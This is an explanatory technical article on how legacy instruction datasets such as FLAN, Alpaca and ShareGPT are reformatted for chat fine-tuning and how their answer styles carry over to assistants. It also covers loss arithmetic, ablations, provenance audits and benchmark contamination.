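# Reusing Old Instruction Datasets in Chat Assistants and the Habits They Pass On

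## How old instruction data is turned into chat data

Legacy instruction data are datasets of instructions and answers that were built for an earlier purpose or model and that developers later reuse to train a new chat assistant. In many of them, a typical entry holds a single instruction and a single answer, and a script has to recast it as an exchange between a user and an assistant before training. The script changes the layout but normally not the answer. So if the old answers were one word long, opened with an apology, or named the company whose model wrote them, the new assistant may take on the same habit. An inherited behaviour is a habit like this, which comes from a model's training data and which its developers did not intend.

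### Base models, fine-tuning and preference tuning

An assistant starts out as a base model, a language model that has learned only to continue text. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its training text contains questions followed by answers, but also exam papers in which one question follows another, so it can continue a user's question with an answer or with another question. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared a dozen instruction datasets but left the plain LLaMA base models out of its open-ended tests, because those models had little ability to follow instructions without further prompt engineering.

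The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example conversations and train the model to reproduce the assistant's replies token by token. These replies come from people or from another model, called the teacher model. The mixture is the set of datasets used in one training stage and their proportions.

Preference tuning normally follows SFT. Each training example has two replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, does this by adjusting the model's own probabilities for the two replies, without a separate scoring model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), found that more SFT on replies from Qwen3 32B, a larger outside model,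 made Ai2's reasoning model worse. Qwen3 32B's replies became useful once the team paired each with a poorer one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the contrast. In SFT the model learns to copy the whole reply, including its quirks, whereas in preference tuning it learns from the difference between two replies, so a quirk that both share should have much less effect.

### Four families of legacy data

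It is convenient to sort the reused datasets by where their replies came from, roughly as Wang and colleagues did. (They also set apart datasets for special skills such as coding, but those came out of the same few methods.)

The oldest instruction datasets are collections of academic tasks. Before chat assistants were common, researchers tested language software on benchmarks, each with its own items and answer key. One benchmark might ask whether a film review was positive, and another whether one sentence followed from another. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built FLAN from 62 such datasets in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates by hand that turned its items into requests in ordinary English. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether one was positive. They wanted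 to find out whether training a model on many kinds of task would improve its performance on kinds it had not been trained on. Super-NaturalInstructions applied the same idea to more than 1,600 tasks, most of which were added to a later version of FLAN. In both collections, most replies are taken directly from the original answer keys.

People wrote the second family of datasets from scratch to train assistants. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's roughly 15,000 entries, including a request to name all the members of The Beatles. For OpenAssistant, a crowd of contributors wrote whole conversations in many languages, playing both the user and the assistant.

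Alpaca is an example of the model-written datasets. Its developers prompted Davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, to write about 52,000 instructions and answers. The method is based on Self-Instruct, in which a model sees a few sample tasks and generates more like them. Every model trained on Alpaca is therefore trained on Davinci-003's output, even if its developers never used Davinci-003 themselves.

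ShareGPT is a collection of real conversations that users had with ChatGPT and other chat systems and then made public. The users asked for programming help, tips on formatting a résumé, role-play for a lesson, and fan fiction. The developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, built it on ShareGPT data but did not release their exact copy, so Wang and colleagues had to use a reconstruction. Like Vicuna's developers, they split long conversations into blocks of at most 2,048 tokens, so some of the training examples begin in the middle of a conversation.

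### One item, step by step

In one item from the FLAN collection, the premise is that one man in a group of four drops a drink. The question is whether this means that a person drops a drink, and the item lists "yes", "it is not possible to tell" and "no" as the permitted answers. The answer key has "yes".

The list of permitted answers is there for scoring. Earlier researchers had scored such items by comparing the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no". Wei and colleagues pointed out that a model can spread its probability over the many ways of saying yes, leaving little for the exact word. So they appended the options to the prompt to make clear which words would count, and a one-word answer suited this scoring well.

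Conversion starts by mapping each dataset's fields to chat messages. The best-known public code for this is Ai2's *Open Instruct* (2023), the repository behind the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where a single preparation command puts every dataset into "the same chatting format". Each original FLAN record has an input field and a target field. The script copies the input into a message with the role "user" and the target into a message with the role "assistant", and adds a line break to the prompt if one seems to be missing. Dolly and Alpaca need slightly more work because they store the instruction separately from any passage it refers to, so the script has to join the two.

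The next step is to put the data into the chat format. A language model receives one long string, so the string needs markers to show who is speaking. Ai2's *Pythia 6.9B Tulu*, a page for one of the resulting models, prescribes a layout in which a special marker on its own line opens the user's message and another opens the assistant's. Wang and colleagues also put an end-of-text marker after every assistant reply. When the finished model produces that marker, the software stops generating and gives the user the next turn.

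The choice of markers is a matter of convention. In the later version of this procedure, documented in Ai2's *Dataset Transformations*, the developer chooses a chat template by name, and different templates put different markers around the same messages. The code then turns the resulting string into token numbers and returns three columns: those numbers, a mask that distinguishes real text from padding, and labels that determine which tokens the model trains on.

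The original FLAN record also included the name of the benchmark, the sub-collection it came from and the type of template, but the script never reads those fields. It writes the label "flan_v2" beside the messages, outside the conversation text that the model is given. Nothing in that text records that the item was once a test of logical inference, or that the answer had to be a single word for a scoring program. The list of options is a partial exception, because a model could in principle learn to be terse only when such a list is present, but part of the FLAN collection has no lists. One item without a list contains a question about what some children did on a certain day, a sentence, and a request to say whether the sentence is the correct answer. A user might well type that into a chat window hoping for some explanation, but the reply in the data is just "yes".

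The conversion leaves the text of the replies unchanged, but their origin is no longer visible. ShareGPT files label each message with its sender. Ai2's script discards any conversation that contains messages from Microsoft's Bing, while another public script relabels messages from ChatGPT, Bing and Google's Bard as "assistant". In the relabeled training data, only the style of the replies distinguishes one company's model from another's.

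### What the training objective rewards

During SFT the model reads the whole conversation, but only the assistant's part counts towards its score. Wang and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised, the loss, as follows (in slightly simplified notation):

$$L = -\sum_{j\,:\,t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it (including the user's message and the markers), $Y$ is the set of tokens in the assistant's replies, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model's current weights $\theta$. The formula adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the reply tokens, each based on everything before it, and reverses the sign. The user's tokens are masked, so they add nothing to the sum, but the probability of every reply token still depends on them. Masking them is common practice and is the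 default in *OpenAIToMessages*, a converter in PyTorch's torchtune fine-tuning library.

The set $Y$ includes the end marker, because Wang and colleagues count every token from the assistant's opening marker up to the next user marker. The loss for the item about the dropped drink therefore has two terms, one for "yes" and one for the end marker (assuming that "yes" is a single token). Suppose the model already favours the right answer and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, but would usually go on to explain the answer, and so gives the end marker only 0.05. With natural logarithms, the first term is 0.51 and the second is 3.00. The end marker accounts for about 85% of the loss on this item, so the training step will mainly teach the model to stop after one word.

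The same arithmetic applies to wording. "Yes, since a man is a person" would be a correct reply and arguably a better one, but the formula measures only the probability of the exact tokens in the data, in order. It has no term for correctness or helpfulness, and it penalizes even a misplaced capital letter or comma. Style should also pass easily from data to model because the manner of answering is often the same across tens of thousands of items, even though the right answer changes, so nearly every example pushes the weights the same way.

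Long replies contribute more to the summed training loss than short ones, unless the training code first averages within each example. A 300-token reply adds 300 terms to the sum, while a one-word reply adds two. The number of entries a dataset adds to a mixture is therefore a poor guide to its influence.

A model can pick up reply length this way, from the position of the end marker. It can also pick up stock phrases. If thousands of replies open by saying that the speaker is an AI language model, each one makes that opening more probable, because the formula treats those tokens like any others. Self-descriptions pass down in the same way but do more damage when they are wrong, and a reply that correctly names its author becomes false when a different model learns to repeat it. Developers have known about this problem from early on. Ai2's script drops any branch of an OpenAssistant conversation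 in which a message mentions OpenAssistant or LAION, the organisation behind it.

Unlike the other features, turn structure enters through $t_{<j}$, the text on which each reply token depends, not through the words of the reply. A single-turn example has one user message and one reply, so nothing in it trains the model to use an earlier exchange, take back a mistake, or notice that the user has changed the subject. Most of the examples that Wang and colleagues trained on were single-turn. Multi-turn data, with several messages on each side, can repeat the same reply across examples. OpenAssistant stores its conversations as trees, in which one message can have several alternative replies, and Ai2's script writes out every path from the root to a tip as a separate conversation. A reply near the root therefore appears once for each path that runs through it, and the loss counts it each time.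 A comment in the script warns of this and recommends training only on the last message of each path.

Because the loss is computed only on replies, a developer can keep an old dataset's questions but remove its habits by having a new teacher model answer them. *Olmo 3* does this for much of the old data it reuses. The SFT mixture for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model has some 2.3 million prompts, including 6,800 from OpenAssistant, with the volunteers' replies replaced by ones from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. FLAN supplies 19,660 of the 200,000 prompts for preference tuning, and the two Qwen models wrote both replies to each. FLAN's one-word answers are gone, and the habits to look for are those of DeepSeek and Qwen. The name of an old dataset in a list of training data therefore proves little about a model's habits unless the reader knows who wrote the replies. The old dataset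 still determines which questions the model is trained on and whether they come one at a time.

### What an ablation can establish

A resemblance between a dataset and a model isn't enough to show that the model inherited a habit from the dataset, because that is a causal claim. A survey of fifty open assistants might find that those with ShareGPT in their training mixture write longer replies. ShareGPT may be the reason, but the same correlation would appear if the teams that used it also tended to have newer base models, whose web text already contained a lot of ChatGPT's prose, or a preference-tuning stage with a judge that favored longer replies.

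An ablation separates them. It trains the same model with and without one ingredient, holds the rest fixed, and compares the results. If replies grow longer only in the run that includes ShareGPT, then the base model and the later stages cannot account for the difference, because both runs had them in common. (Chance still can, which is a reason to repeat the runs.)

In an ablation, Wei and colleagues trained one model on plain inputs and outputs, one on inputs preceded by the task and dataset name, and one, FLAN, on inputs with instructions in ordinary English. Given ordinary instructions for kinds of task they had not been trained on, the models averaged 37.3, 46.6 and 55.2 respectively. Instructions without dataset names generalised better, so leaving the names out of prompts was not careless. Small differences in such tables can mislead, though. When the researchers used dataset names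 at test time as well as in training, the model trained with names beat FLAN at logical inference, 60.2 to 56.2, but largely because of one benchmark with only 56 items.

Wang and colleagues ran something close to an ablation of whole datasets. They trained one copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each of their twelve datasets, using the same training recipe. Differences between the copies must therefore come from the data or from chance, but they don't show which property of the data caused them, because datasets such as Dolly and ShareGPT differ in size, subject matter, authorship and length all at once. The mixing experiments in *Olmo 3* have a similar weakness. The team started from a base mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. Adding WildChat (another collection of real user conversations) and OpenAssistant together raised the score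 on a test of following precise instructions from 35.7 to 48.8 and lowered the score on one of two coding tests from 35.4 to 28.7. But the larger mix also meant more training, which may explain some of the gain. Two further runs compared kinds of data more cleanly by replacing the code portion of the base mix instead of adding to it.

A cleaner comparison keeps the questions fixed and changes only the replies. The GPT4-Alpaca dataset allows this because it pairs Alpaca's instructions with new answers by GPT-4. When a 13-billion-parameter model was trained on these answers instead of the original ones, its win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its reply to one by Davinci-003) rose from 21.9% to 63.1%. Since the instructions were the same, the difference came from the replies. But GPT-4's answers were also much longer than the old ones, so the judge could have been responding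 to their quality or their length. Separating the two would require training a third model on GPT-4 answers of the old length.

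## What audits of dataset ancestry show about reuse

Researchers can't run an ablation on a legacy dataset unless they know it is in the training mixture. Often they don't, because developers build new datasets out of old ones, and people who repackage a collection tend to cite the package and not its contents. Provenance audits try to recover the missing information. Some auditors use documents to reconstruct a dataset's data lineage, the chain of earlier datasets from which it derives. Others examine a finished model for traces of its training data.

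### Licences and missing labels

The best-known audit of documents began as an inquiry into copyright. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) examined 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 separate datasets. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence statement they could find on the code-hosting site GitHub, the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face and the index Papers with Code, and in the original paper. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's own creators had attached to the data rather than to the accompanying code. If they found several, they recorded the strictest conditions.

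On each of the three sites, around 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. The annotators' own searching cut this to about 31%. Hugging Face's labels matched the annotators' for only 35% of the datasets, and Longpre and colleagues counted its label as too permissive for 27%, or 505 datasets. But that count includes 217 datasets that had restrictions and no label on Hugging Face, and another 164 that had a commercial label where the annotators could find no licence. For 122 datasets, about 7% of the whole, Hugging Face listed commercial use as allowed but the annotators found a non-commercial or academic-only licence. Missing information was therefore a much bigger problem than false information. The false labels seem to come mostly from uploaders who mistook the code's licence for the data's.

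Licensing records for datasets are still sparse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 3.5% of 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences included the full licence text, and only 3.0% had a valid copyright notice naming a rights holder. A missing licence text differs from a wrong label, but both make it similarly hard for later users to find out whose data they have.

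Longpre and colleagues trained no models, so their audit has no results on model behaviour, but they did record the average length of the answers in each collection. The average was 6 characters in one version of Tasksource (another academic task collection), 128 in the FLAN collection, 270 in Alpaca and about 1,000 in ShareGPT. Answers in commercially usable datasets averaged about 103 characters, and those in restricted datasets were several times longer. (The paper gives two averages for the restricted group, 677 and 1,581, so the size of the gap is uncertain.) Part of this gap comes from how the auditors classified licences. OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to develop competing models, and the auditors counted those terms as a non-commercial licence, which put many model-written datasets, with their long answers, in the restricted group. Still, a developer who keeps only commercially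 usable data will also be selecting for short answers, perhaps without meaning to.

The annotators also noted how many turns each conversation had and whether a collection contained OpenAI output. They didn't look at what the answers said, so they didn't count how many were refusals or named the company whose model wrote them.

### A family tree of 430 datasets

Longpre and colleagues' volunteers went through about 500 papers by hand, which is slow. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models for most of this work. They started from 83 popular datasets for general chat, mathematics, code and science and searched for each one's ancestors.

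A program takes the next dataset from a queue and checks that it exists on Hugging Face. One language-model agent reads the dataset's description page and picks out links to papers, code repositories and blog posts, which other agents fetch and summarize. Further agents use the collected text to list the datasets that went into this one, leaving out any that appear only as benchmarks or points of comparison. For each source, they record how the developers used it, a confidence level and the supporting evidence. A last agent merges duplicates, matches informal names to exact Hugging Face identifiers, and removes any source newer than the dataset supposedly derived from it. The program then adds the remaining sources to the queue. The search stops at datasets that have no identifiable sources or that came out before 2020.

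The resulting graph has 430 datasets joined by 971 links. Human experts reviewed the links in which the agents had low confidence, so mistakes the agents were confident about could get through. At least one date looks like such a mistake. The published tables date FineWeb, a corpus of web text that Hugging Face released in 2024, to September 2021.

FLAN has seven direct descendants, the most of any general-purpose dataset. Alpaca has six, and an unfiltered copy of ShareGPT has five. All three are legacy instruction datasets, and their answers differ in length by a factor of about eight. These counts are small compared with that of MATH, a set of competition problems with 19 direct descendants. They also leave out indirect reuse, since a dataset that absorbed FLAN as part of a larger collection counts as a direct descendant of that collection only.

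The kind of link between datasets matters more for inherited behaviour than the number of links. Li and colleagues distinguish five kinds. In direct inclusion, developers copy the old items unchanged, including the answers. In chain-of-thought distillation, they keep the question but replace the answer with a new one, including the reasoning, written by a stronger model. The other three are rewriting the old question, using old items as seeds for new questions and answers, and combining material from several sources. Many dataset makers say only that their data is "based on" an earlier source. The agent then guesses the kind of link from context or defaults to direct inclusion, so the graph may overstate how much old text survives word for word.

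The graph can also miss sources. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't recover any that a dataset's makers failed to report or deliberately hid. If the makers report no sources at all, the dataset appears in the graph as an original work, or root. About 68% of the general-purpose datasets in the graph are roots, and there is no way to tell from the graph how many are really original.

The number of new general-purpose roots fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the gathering of fresh general text has levelled off. They may be right, but their way of selecting datasets would produce some decline even if people were still creating original data at the old rate. A dataset enters the graph only if it is one of the 83 starting points or an ancestor of one, and Li and colleagues chose the 83 partly for their downloads, likes and citations. A root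 released in 2025 had had little time to become popular or to acquire popular descendants.

### Overlap and contamination

When two sources in a mixture derive from the same dataset, its items can appear twice. Li and colleagues measured this by looking for items whose instruction, input and output all matched. Redundancy exceeded 1% in 17 of the 83 starting datasets and was highest in open-instruct-v1, a general-purpose collection from 2023, at 46.48%.

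They attribute that figure to open-instruct-v1 including both Alpaca and Self-Instruct, which they list as a source of Alpaca. It's hard to see how this alone could produce so many exact copies, because Davinci-003 generated Alpaca's entries afresh rather than copying them from Self-Instruct. The count of duplicates doesn't depend on this explanation. An answer that appears twice influences the model twice during training, and a developer who thinks of the collection as a broad mix of sources will misjudge how much weight each source has.

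Caco-1.3M, a set of 1.3 million reasoning examples, is the clearest measured case of a dataset inheriting material unnoticed. It contains 1,672 of the 4,406 problems (37.95%) in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems. Its developers did not add the benchmark themselves. The problems came from two earlier datasets they reused, DeepScaleR-Preview and Big-Math-RL-Verified, which contained 79.48% and 57.97% of Omni-MATH. A model trained on Caco-1.3M could therefore score well on the benchmark partly because it had already seen the problems. *Tracing the Roots* reported the leak, and seven of the eight people credited with Caco-1.3M also worked on that paper, which suggests that developers can easily miss such leaks in their own datasets.

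Similar leaks turned up in 19 datasets across five benchmarks. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset for preference tuning, contains 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. These counts include only exact matches, so they leave out reworded questions.

The 1,672 matched problems in Caco-1.3M are over a third of the benchmark but only about 0.13% of the dataset. That is enough to spoil a test score but probably far too little to change a model's manner. The match also covers only the questions, so it does not show whose answers came with them. More generally, Li and colleagues measured overlap and contamination, not behaviour. They did not train models to test whether descendants of FLAN are terse or descendants of ShareGPT long-winded. They also did not score datasets for sycophancy or trace refusals to particular training examples, as other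 researchers have done.

For *OpenDataArena* (2025), researchers at the same laboratory fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Qwen families on more than 120 datasets, one at a time, with the same settings throughout. Across the more than 600 runs, only the dataset varies for a given base model, much as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of twelve datasets. The researchers scored the models on 22 benchmarks of general ability, mathematics, code and reasoning. The design would also suit a study of inherited habits well if someone measured reply length, refusals and self-descriptions in the same models.

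### Old data in current mixtures

Old datasets are still in circulation. Alpaca, its GPT-4 version and Dolly were among the 83 datasets that Li and colleagues selected in 2026. Their graph also includes the SFT mixture of Tülu 3, a family of assistants that Ai2 released in November 2024. The mixture has 939,000 examples and 18 direct sources. Its lineage is eight levels deep, the second deepest they found, so looking up all 18 sources covers only the top level.

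In Dolci, the data for Ai2's later Olmo 3 models, FLAN still supplies almost 10% of the preference-tuning prompts for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and OpenAssistant supplies about 0.3% of that model's SFT prompts. Newer models wrote the replies to both sets of prompts, so this reuse is closer to distillation than to direct inclusion.

Li and colleagues observe that instructions often stay the same through several rounds of reuse while teacher models supply new responses, which narrows the range of questions. To counter this, they built a dataset of 570,000 instructions sampled only from root datasets. It scored 452 on the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a dataset effectively contains, compared with 376 for the larger Tülu 3 mixture. They compared only the instructions, so these scores don't measure how varied the answers are.

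### Audits that start from the model

When the documents don't identify a model's training data, the model itself may still contain traces of it. Three methods published in 2026 look for these traces, and they differ mainly in how much access the auditor needs.

A developer who controls the training run can build the audit into it. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each training dataset a tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model trained on every example in two forms, one with the ordinary prompt and reply and the other with a debug marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the reply. It learned to add the source dataset's tag to its reply only when the marker is present.

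They tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models. SFT used four datasets: facts about invented authors, medical questions, TruthfulQA, and a collection of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning then added a fifth, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On held-out questions, both models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier trained to guess the dataset was right about 98% of the time, so the tag may be little more than a topic label.

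Mo and colleagues reply with two results. When they converted open questions to multiple choice, so that the answer was a single letter, the outside methods largely failed but the tagged models did not. When they wrote entirely new questions about the invented authors, the tagged models got every tag right. Neither result settles the matter. In the first test, a tagged model still reads the whole question before it answers. In the second, the invented authors appear in only one of the five datasets, so their names alone identify the source.

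A developer tracing an inherited habit would want the tag to identify where the manner of answering came from, rather than the topic. If an assistant learned one-word answers from FLAN and replies "yes" to a cooking question, the useful tag would be FLAN's, even if the only recipes in the training data came from ShareGPT. Mo and colleagues used datasets that differ plainly in subject, and none of their tests separates the origin of a topic from the origin of a manner of answering. They note that the method can't be applied to an existing model and might not scale to very many overlapping sources. The tags also can be no better than the developer's own records. If open-instruct-v1 goes in under one tag, the tags won't show that some of it was Alpaca.

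*Refinement Provenance Inference* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem related to rewriting legacy data. Developers often have a language model polish old prompts while leaving the answers unchanged. The problem is whether an auditor, given a finished model and an item known to be in its training data, can tell if the model was trained on the original prompt or the polished one.

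The test uses the answer, which is the same whether or not the prompt was polished. The auditor gives the model a prompt with its reference answer and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer. The auditor then uses these probabilities to calculate several measures, such as the average probability, how often the right token ranks near the top, and how far fine-tuning has shifted each measure from the base model. To learn which patterns go with polished prompts, the auditor fine-tunes a second model from the same base on data whose history is known, trains a classifier on that model's measures, and applies it to the suspect model.

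Yin and colleagues polished half of the prompts in a set of school mathematics problems and a set of programming problems. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 across six models and two polishing models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen polished prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen original one, so 0.5 is guessing. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of original prompts, the classifier caught between 14% and 22% of the polished mathematics prompts. Training it on one polishing model's output and testing it on the other's made little difference, so it isn't just detecting one model's style.

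This is evidence that the wrapper leaves a detectable trace even when the answers don't change. But the trace is too faint to judge any single item reliably, and it weakens when developers polish a smaller share of the prompts or fine-tune for fewer steps. The auditor also needs token probabilities, the base model, a reference answer, and prior knowledge that the item was in the training data. Auditors lack that prior knowledge when the source is undocumented.

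Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present the Distribution Provenance Audit in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*. It needs only a model's outputs and a sample of the suspected training data. It is based on the idea that a model fine-tuned on a dataset will produce text that resembles the dataset overall, even if no sentence matches.

Getting representative text out of the model is harder than it sounds. If the auditor prompts it with questions from the suspected dataset, an innocent model may produce similar answers merely because the questions invite them. Huang and colleagues therefore begin with blank or generic prompts, turn the outputs into slightly altered new prompts, and repeat until they have about 2,000 outputs. They then compare these with the suspected data in both meaning and vocabulary. Each word $w$ in a dataset $D$ gets a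 relevance score,

$$r(w) = \sqrt{f_D(w)}\,\log\frac{f_D(w)}{f_L(w)}$$

where $f_D(w)$ is the word's frequency in the dataset and $f_L(w)$ its frequency in ordinary language. The score is high for words that are both common in the dataset and unusual elsewhere. It feeds into a measure of similar meaning, $m$, and a measure of different vocabulary, $\gamma$, which combine as

$$\Delta = \frac{m}{e^{k\gamma}}$$

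with $k$ a constant. Two sets of medical texts show why both parts are needed. Entries from a medical wiki and a set of medical flashcards are fairly alike in meaning ($m = 0.762$), but their vocabulary differs enough to make the divisor 1.572, so the similarity comes out at only 0.485. A paraphrased copy of the wiki scores 0.811. The audit reports that a model used the data only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies above 0.5.

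In experiments on medical and legal text, the audit correctly identified 95.62% of the cases of reuse and wrongly flagged 4.38% of the cases without it. Those rates are averages over the range of thresholds in which the method worked well. Huang and colleagues chose that range using the same datasets, so the audit might be less accurate on new cases. It still worked when they paraphrased the training data or passed it through a teacher model first. One reason is that stock phrases can evidently survive rewriting. The words "Chat", "Doctor" and "query" were distinctive of one online clinic's replies, and all three remained among the eight most characteristic words of a model whose training data another language model had rewritten.

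Huang and colleagues say the evidence weakens or disappears when the suspected data is statistically indistinguishable from an innocent alternative, or when a small amount of it is heavily mixed into other material. The second condition is normal for legacy data. They trained models on mixtures of court rulings from Delaware and Arizona, with each state making up at least 25%. Even so, the model with 25% Delaware text scored 0.659 against a pure Delaware sample and 0.647 against a pure Arizona one, although three quarters of its data came from Arizona. OpenAssistant's share of the SFT prompts for Olmo 3's reasoning model is about one-eightieth of that 25%.

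## Short answers inherited from academic task collections

Chat assistants trained on academic task collections should easily learn to answer briefly, because the answers in those collections are mostly labels, names and short phrases. Much of the evidence that they do comes from a comparison of twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues published in June 2023. At the time, some developers were advertising assistants trained on open data as nearly equal to ChatGPT.

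### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of LLaMA 13B on each dataset for two epochs, updating all of the model's weights. They sampled 100,000 examples each from FLAN V2 and CoT, a set of academic problems with human-written reasoning.

The two most relevant tests here are MMLU and AlpacaEval. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model gets credit for choosing the right letter. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended instructions of the kind a user might type into a chat window. GPT-4 judges the model's reply against Davinci-003's, with the two shown in random order.

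| Training data | Mean reply length in the data (tokens) | MMLU (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LLaMA 13B) | – | 42.3 | – |
| FLAN V2 | 31.2 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 38.7 | 49.7 | 4.2 |
| CoT | 53.2 | 44.2 | 6.0 |
| Baize (ChatGPT talking to itself) | 52.8 | 43.7 | 21.9 |
| Alpaca | 64.6 | 45.0 | 21.9 |
| OpenAssistant | 212.5 | 43.3 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 357.8 | 49.3 | 70.5 |

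Of the twelve datasets, FLAN V2 produced the highest MMLU score and the lowest win rate. GPT-4 preferred the FLAN-trained model's reply to Davinci-003's in only about one in thirty comparisons. The table's lengths look reliable, at least relative to each other. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) gives 27.7 tokens for FLAN V2, 56.4 for Alpaca and 189.1 for OpenAssistant, all 11 to 13% lower than the table's figures, as one would expect from a different tokenizer.

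### Why the knowledge score and the chat score come apart

An MMLU answer is a single letter, so a model that stops after "B" loses no points. Many FLAN items also ask the model to choose from a list, so training on FLAN is good preparation for multiple-choice tests like MMLU.

Some of the gain on MMLU seems to come from knowing how to take the test. When Wang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, plain LLaMA 13B rose from 42.3 to 46.4, while the FLAN-trained copy rose only from 50.6 to 51.2. This reduced FLAN's advantage from 8.3 points to 4.8. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, found something similar with LLaMA 7B. Training on FLAN V2 raised its MMLU score from 31.1 to 45.2 and cut the gap between its best and worst results under three instructions from 1.6 points to 0.3. But training on ShareGPT gave almost the same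 numbers, 45.3 and 0.3, so a model can also learn to take the test from long conversations.

AlpacaEval penalizes exactly what MMLU ignores. If a user asks whether a plan is sensible, "yes" may be correct and still lose to a paragraph that gives reasons. (GPT-4 also tends to prefer longer replies as such, so the win rate probably exaggerates the difference in quality.)

Some academic tests go further and reward brevity. TyDiQA asks questions in eleven languages about a supplied passage, and its F1 score measures how closely the words of the answer match a reference, so extra words lower it. Training LLaMA 13B on FLAN V2 raised its score from 43.2 to 47.2, while training it on ShareGPT lowered the score to 30.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that many datasets contain too little multilingual text and that the models forgot some of what they knew. But OpenAssistant's conversations are in many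 languages and it still lowered the score to 33.4, so wordy answers seem at least as likely a cause. A developer who tested only on benchmarks like MMLU and TyDiQA could easily conclude that FLAN was the best of these datasets for an assistant.

### The same result with another training method

*QLoRA* (2023) introduced a way to fine-tune large models with little memory by compressing and freezing the base model and training only small added matrices. It also compared eight datasets by fine-tuning LLaMA models of four sizes on them. FLAN v2 gave the best MMLU score at every size. To evaluate chat, GPT-4 scored each model's replies to 80 prompts alongside ChatGPT's, giving each reply a mark out of ten. The model's result was then expressed as a percentage of ChatGPT's score.

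| Model size | FLAN v2: MMLU | OpenAssistant: MMLU | FLAN v2: chat score | OpenAssistant: chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44.5 | 36.6 | 44.8% | 87.0% |
| 13B | 51.4 | 46.4 | 47.0% | 90.4% |
| 33B | 59.2 | 57.0 | 38.0% | 97.8% |
| 65B | 63.9 | 62.2 | 48.4% | 99.3% |

The chat scores are imprecise because GPT-4 gave higher scores to whichever reply it read first. The 33B FLAN model scored 26.3% when ChatGPT's reply came first and 49.7% when its own did. Even the higher figure is far below every OpenAssistant model's score.

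The habit persists in larger models. From 7B to 65B, the OpenAssistant models improved by about 12 points on the chat test and the FLAN models by less than 4. FLAN's benefit for knowledge almost vanished at 65B, where the plain model already scored 63.4 on MMLU and FLAN added half a point.

Like the comparison of twelve datasets, this one can't separate the effect of reply length from the effects of the datasets' other differences. Training also differed slightly, because the loss covered users' messages as well as replies for OpenAssistant, but only the response for datasets with a clear split between instruction and response.

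### How much of a mixture is FLAN?

Few developers would train a chat assistant on FLAN alone. Wang and colleagues trained their assistant, Tülu, on a mixture they called Human+GPT, which combines FLAN V2, CoT, Dolly and OpenAssistant with GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. FLAN supplies 100,000 of the mixture's 490,694 examples, or about 20%.

FLAN's share of the text that the model learns to write is much smaller. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples with an average of $\ell_i$ reply tokens each, its share of all reply tokens is

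$$w_i = \frac{n_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_k n_k\,\ell_k}$$

For FLAN the numerator is 100,000 × 31.2, or 3.12 million tokens. The denominator depends on how one reads the lengths that Wang and colleagues list. Their ShareGPT conversations average 3.2 exchanges, and the 357.8 tokens could be the length of one reply or of all the replies in a conversation. (The same doubt applies to OpenAssistant, with 1.6 exchanges. The other five datasets have only one.)

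| Dataset | Share of examples | Share of reply tokens, if lengths are per conversation | Share of reply tokens, if lengths are per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | 20.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| CoT | 20.4% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| ShareGPT | 34.4% | 69.1% | 86.0% |
| The other four | 24.8% | 21.2% | 10.2% |

The 357.8-token figure is more likely the length of a single reply than of a whole conversation. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, the average ShareGPT answer is about 1,000 characters long. Their figures for FLAN and Alpaca imply roughly four characters per token, which makes that answer around 240 tokens. This is closer to 357.8 than to 112, the length of one reply if 357.8 tokens covered a whole conversation.

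FLAN's effect on the model then depends on how the training code averages the loss. If the code averages over all reply tokens together, FLAN has 1.4% of the weight (or 3.6%). If it averages within each example first and then across examples, FLAN has 20.4%, about fifteen times as much, because each example then has the same total weight, however short its reply. Each token in a two-token reply ("yes" and the end marker) gets half of that weight, while each token in a 300-token reply gets a three-hundredth. Code that averages over the tokens in each small batch falls between these two cases, and the smaller the batch, the closer it comes to the second.

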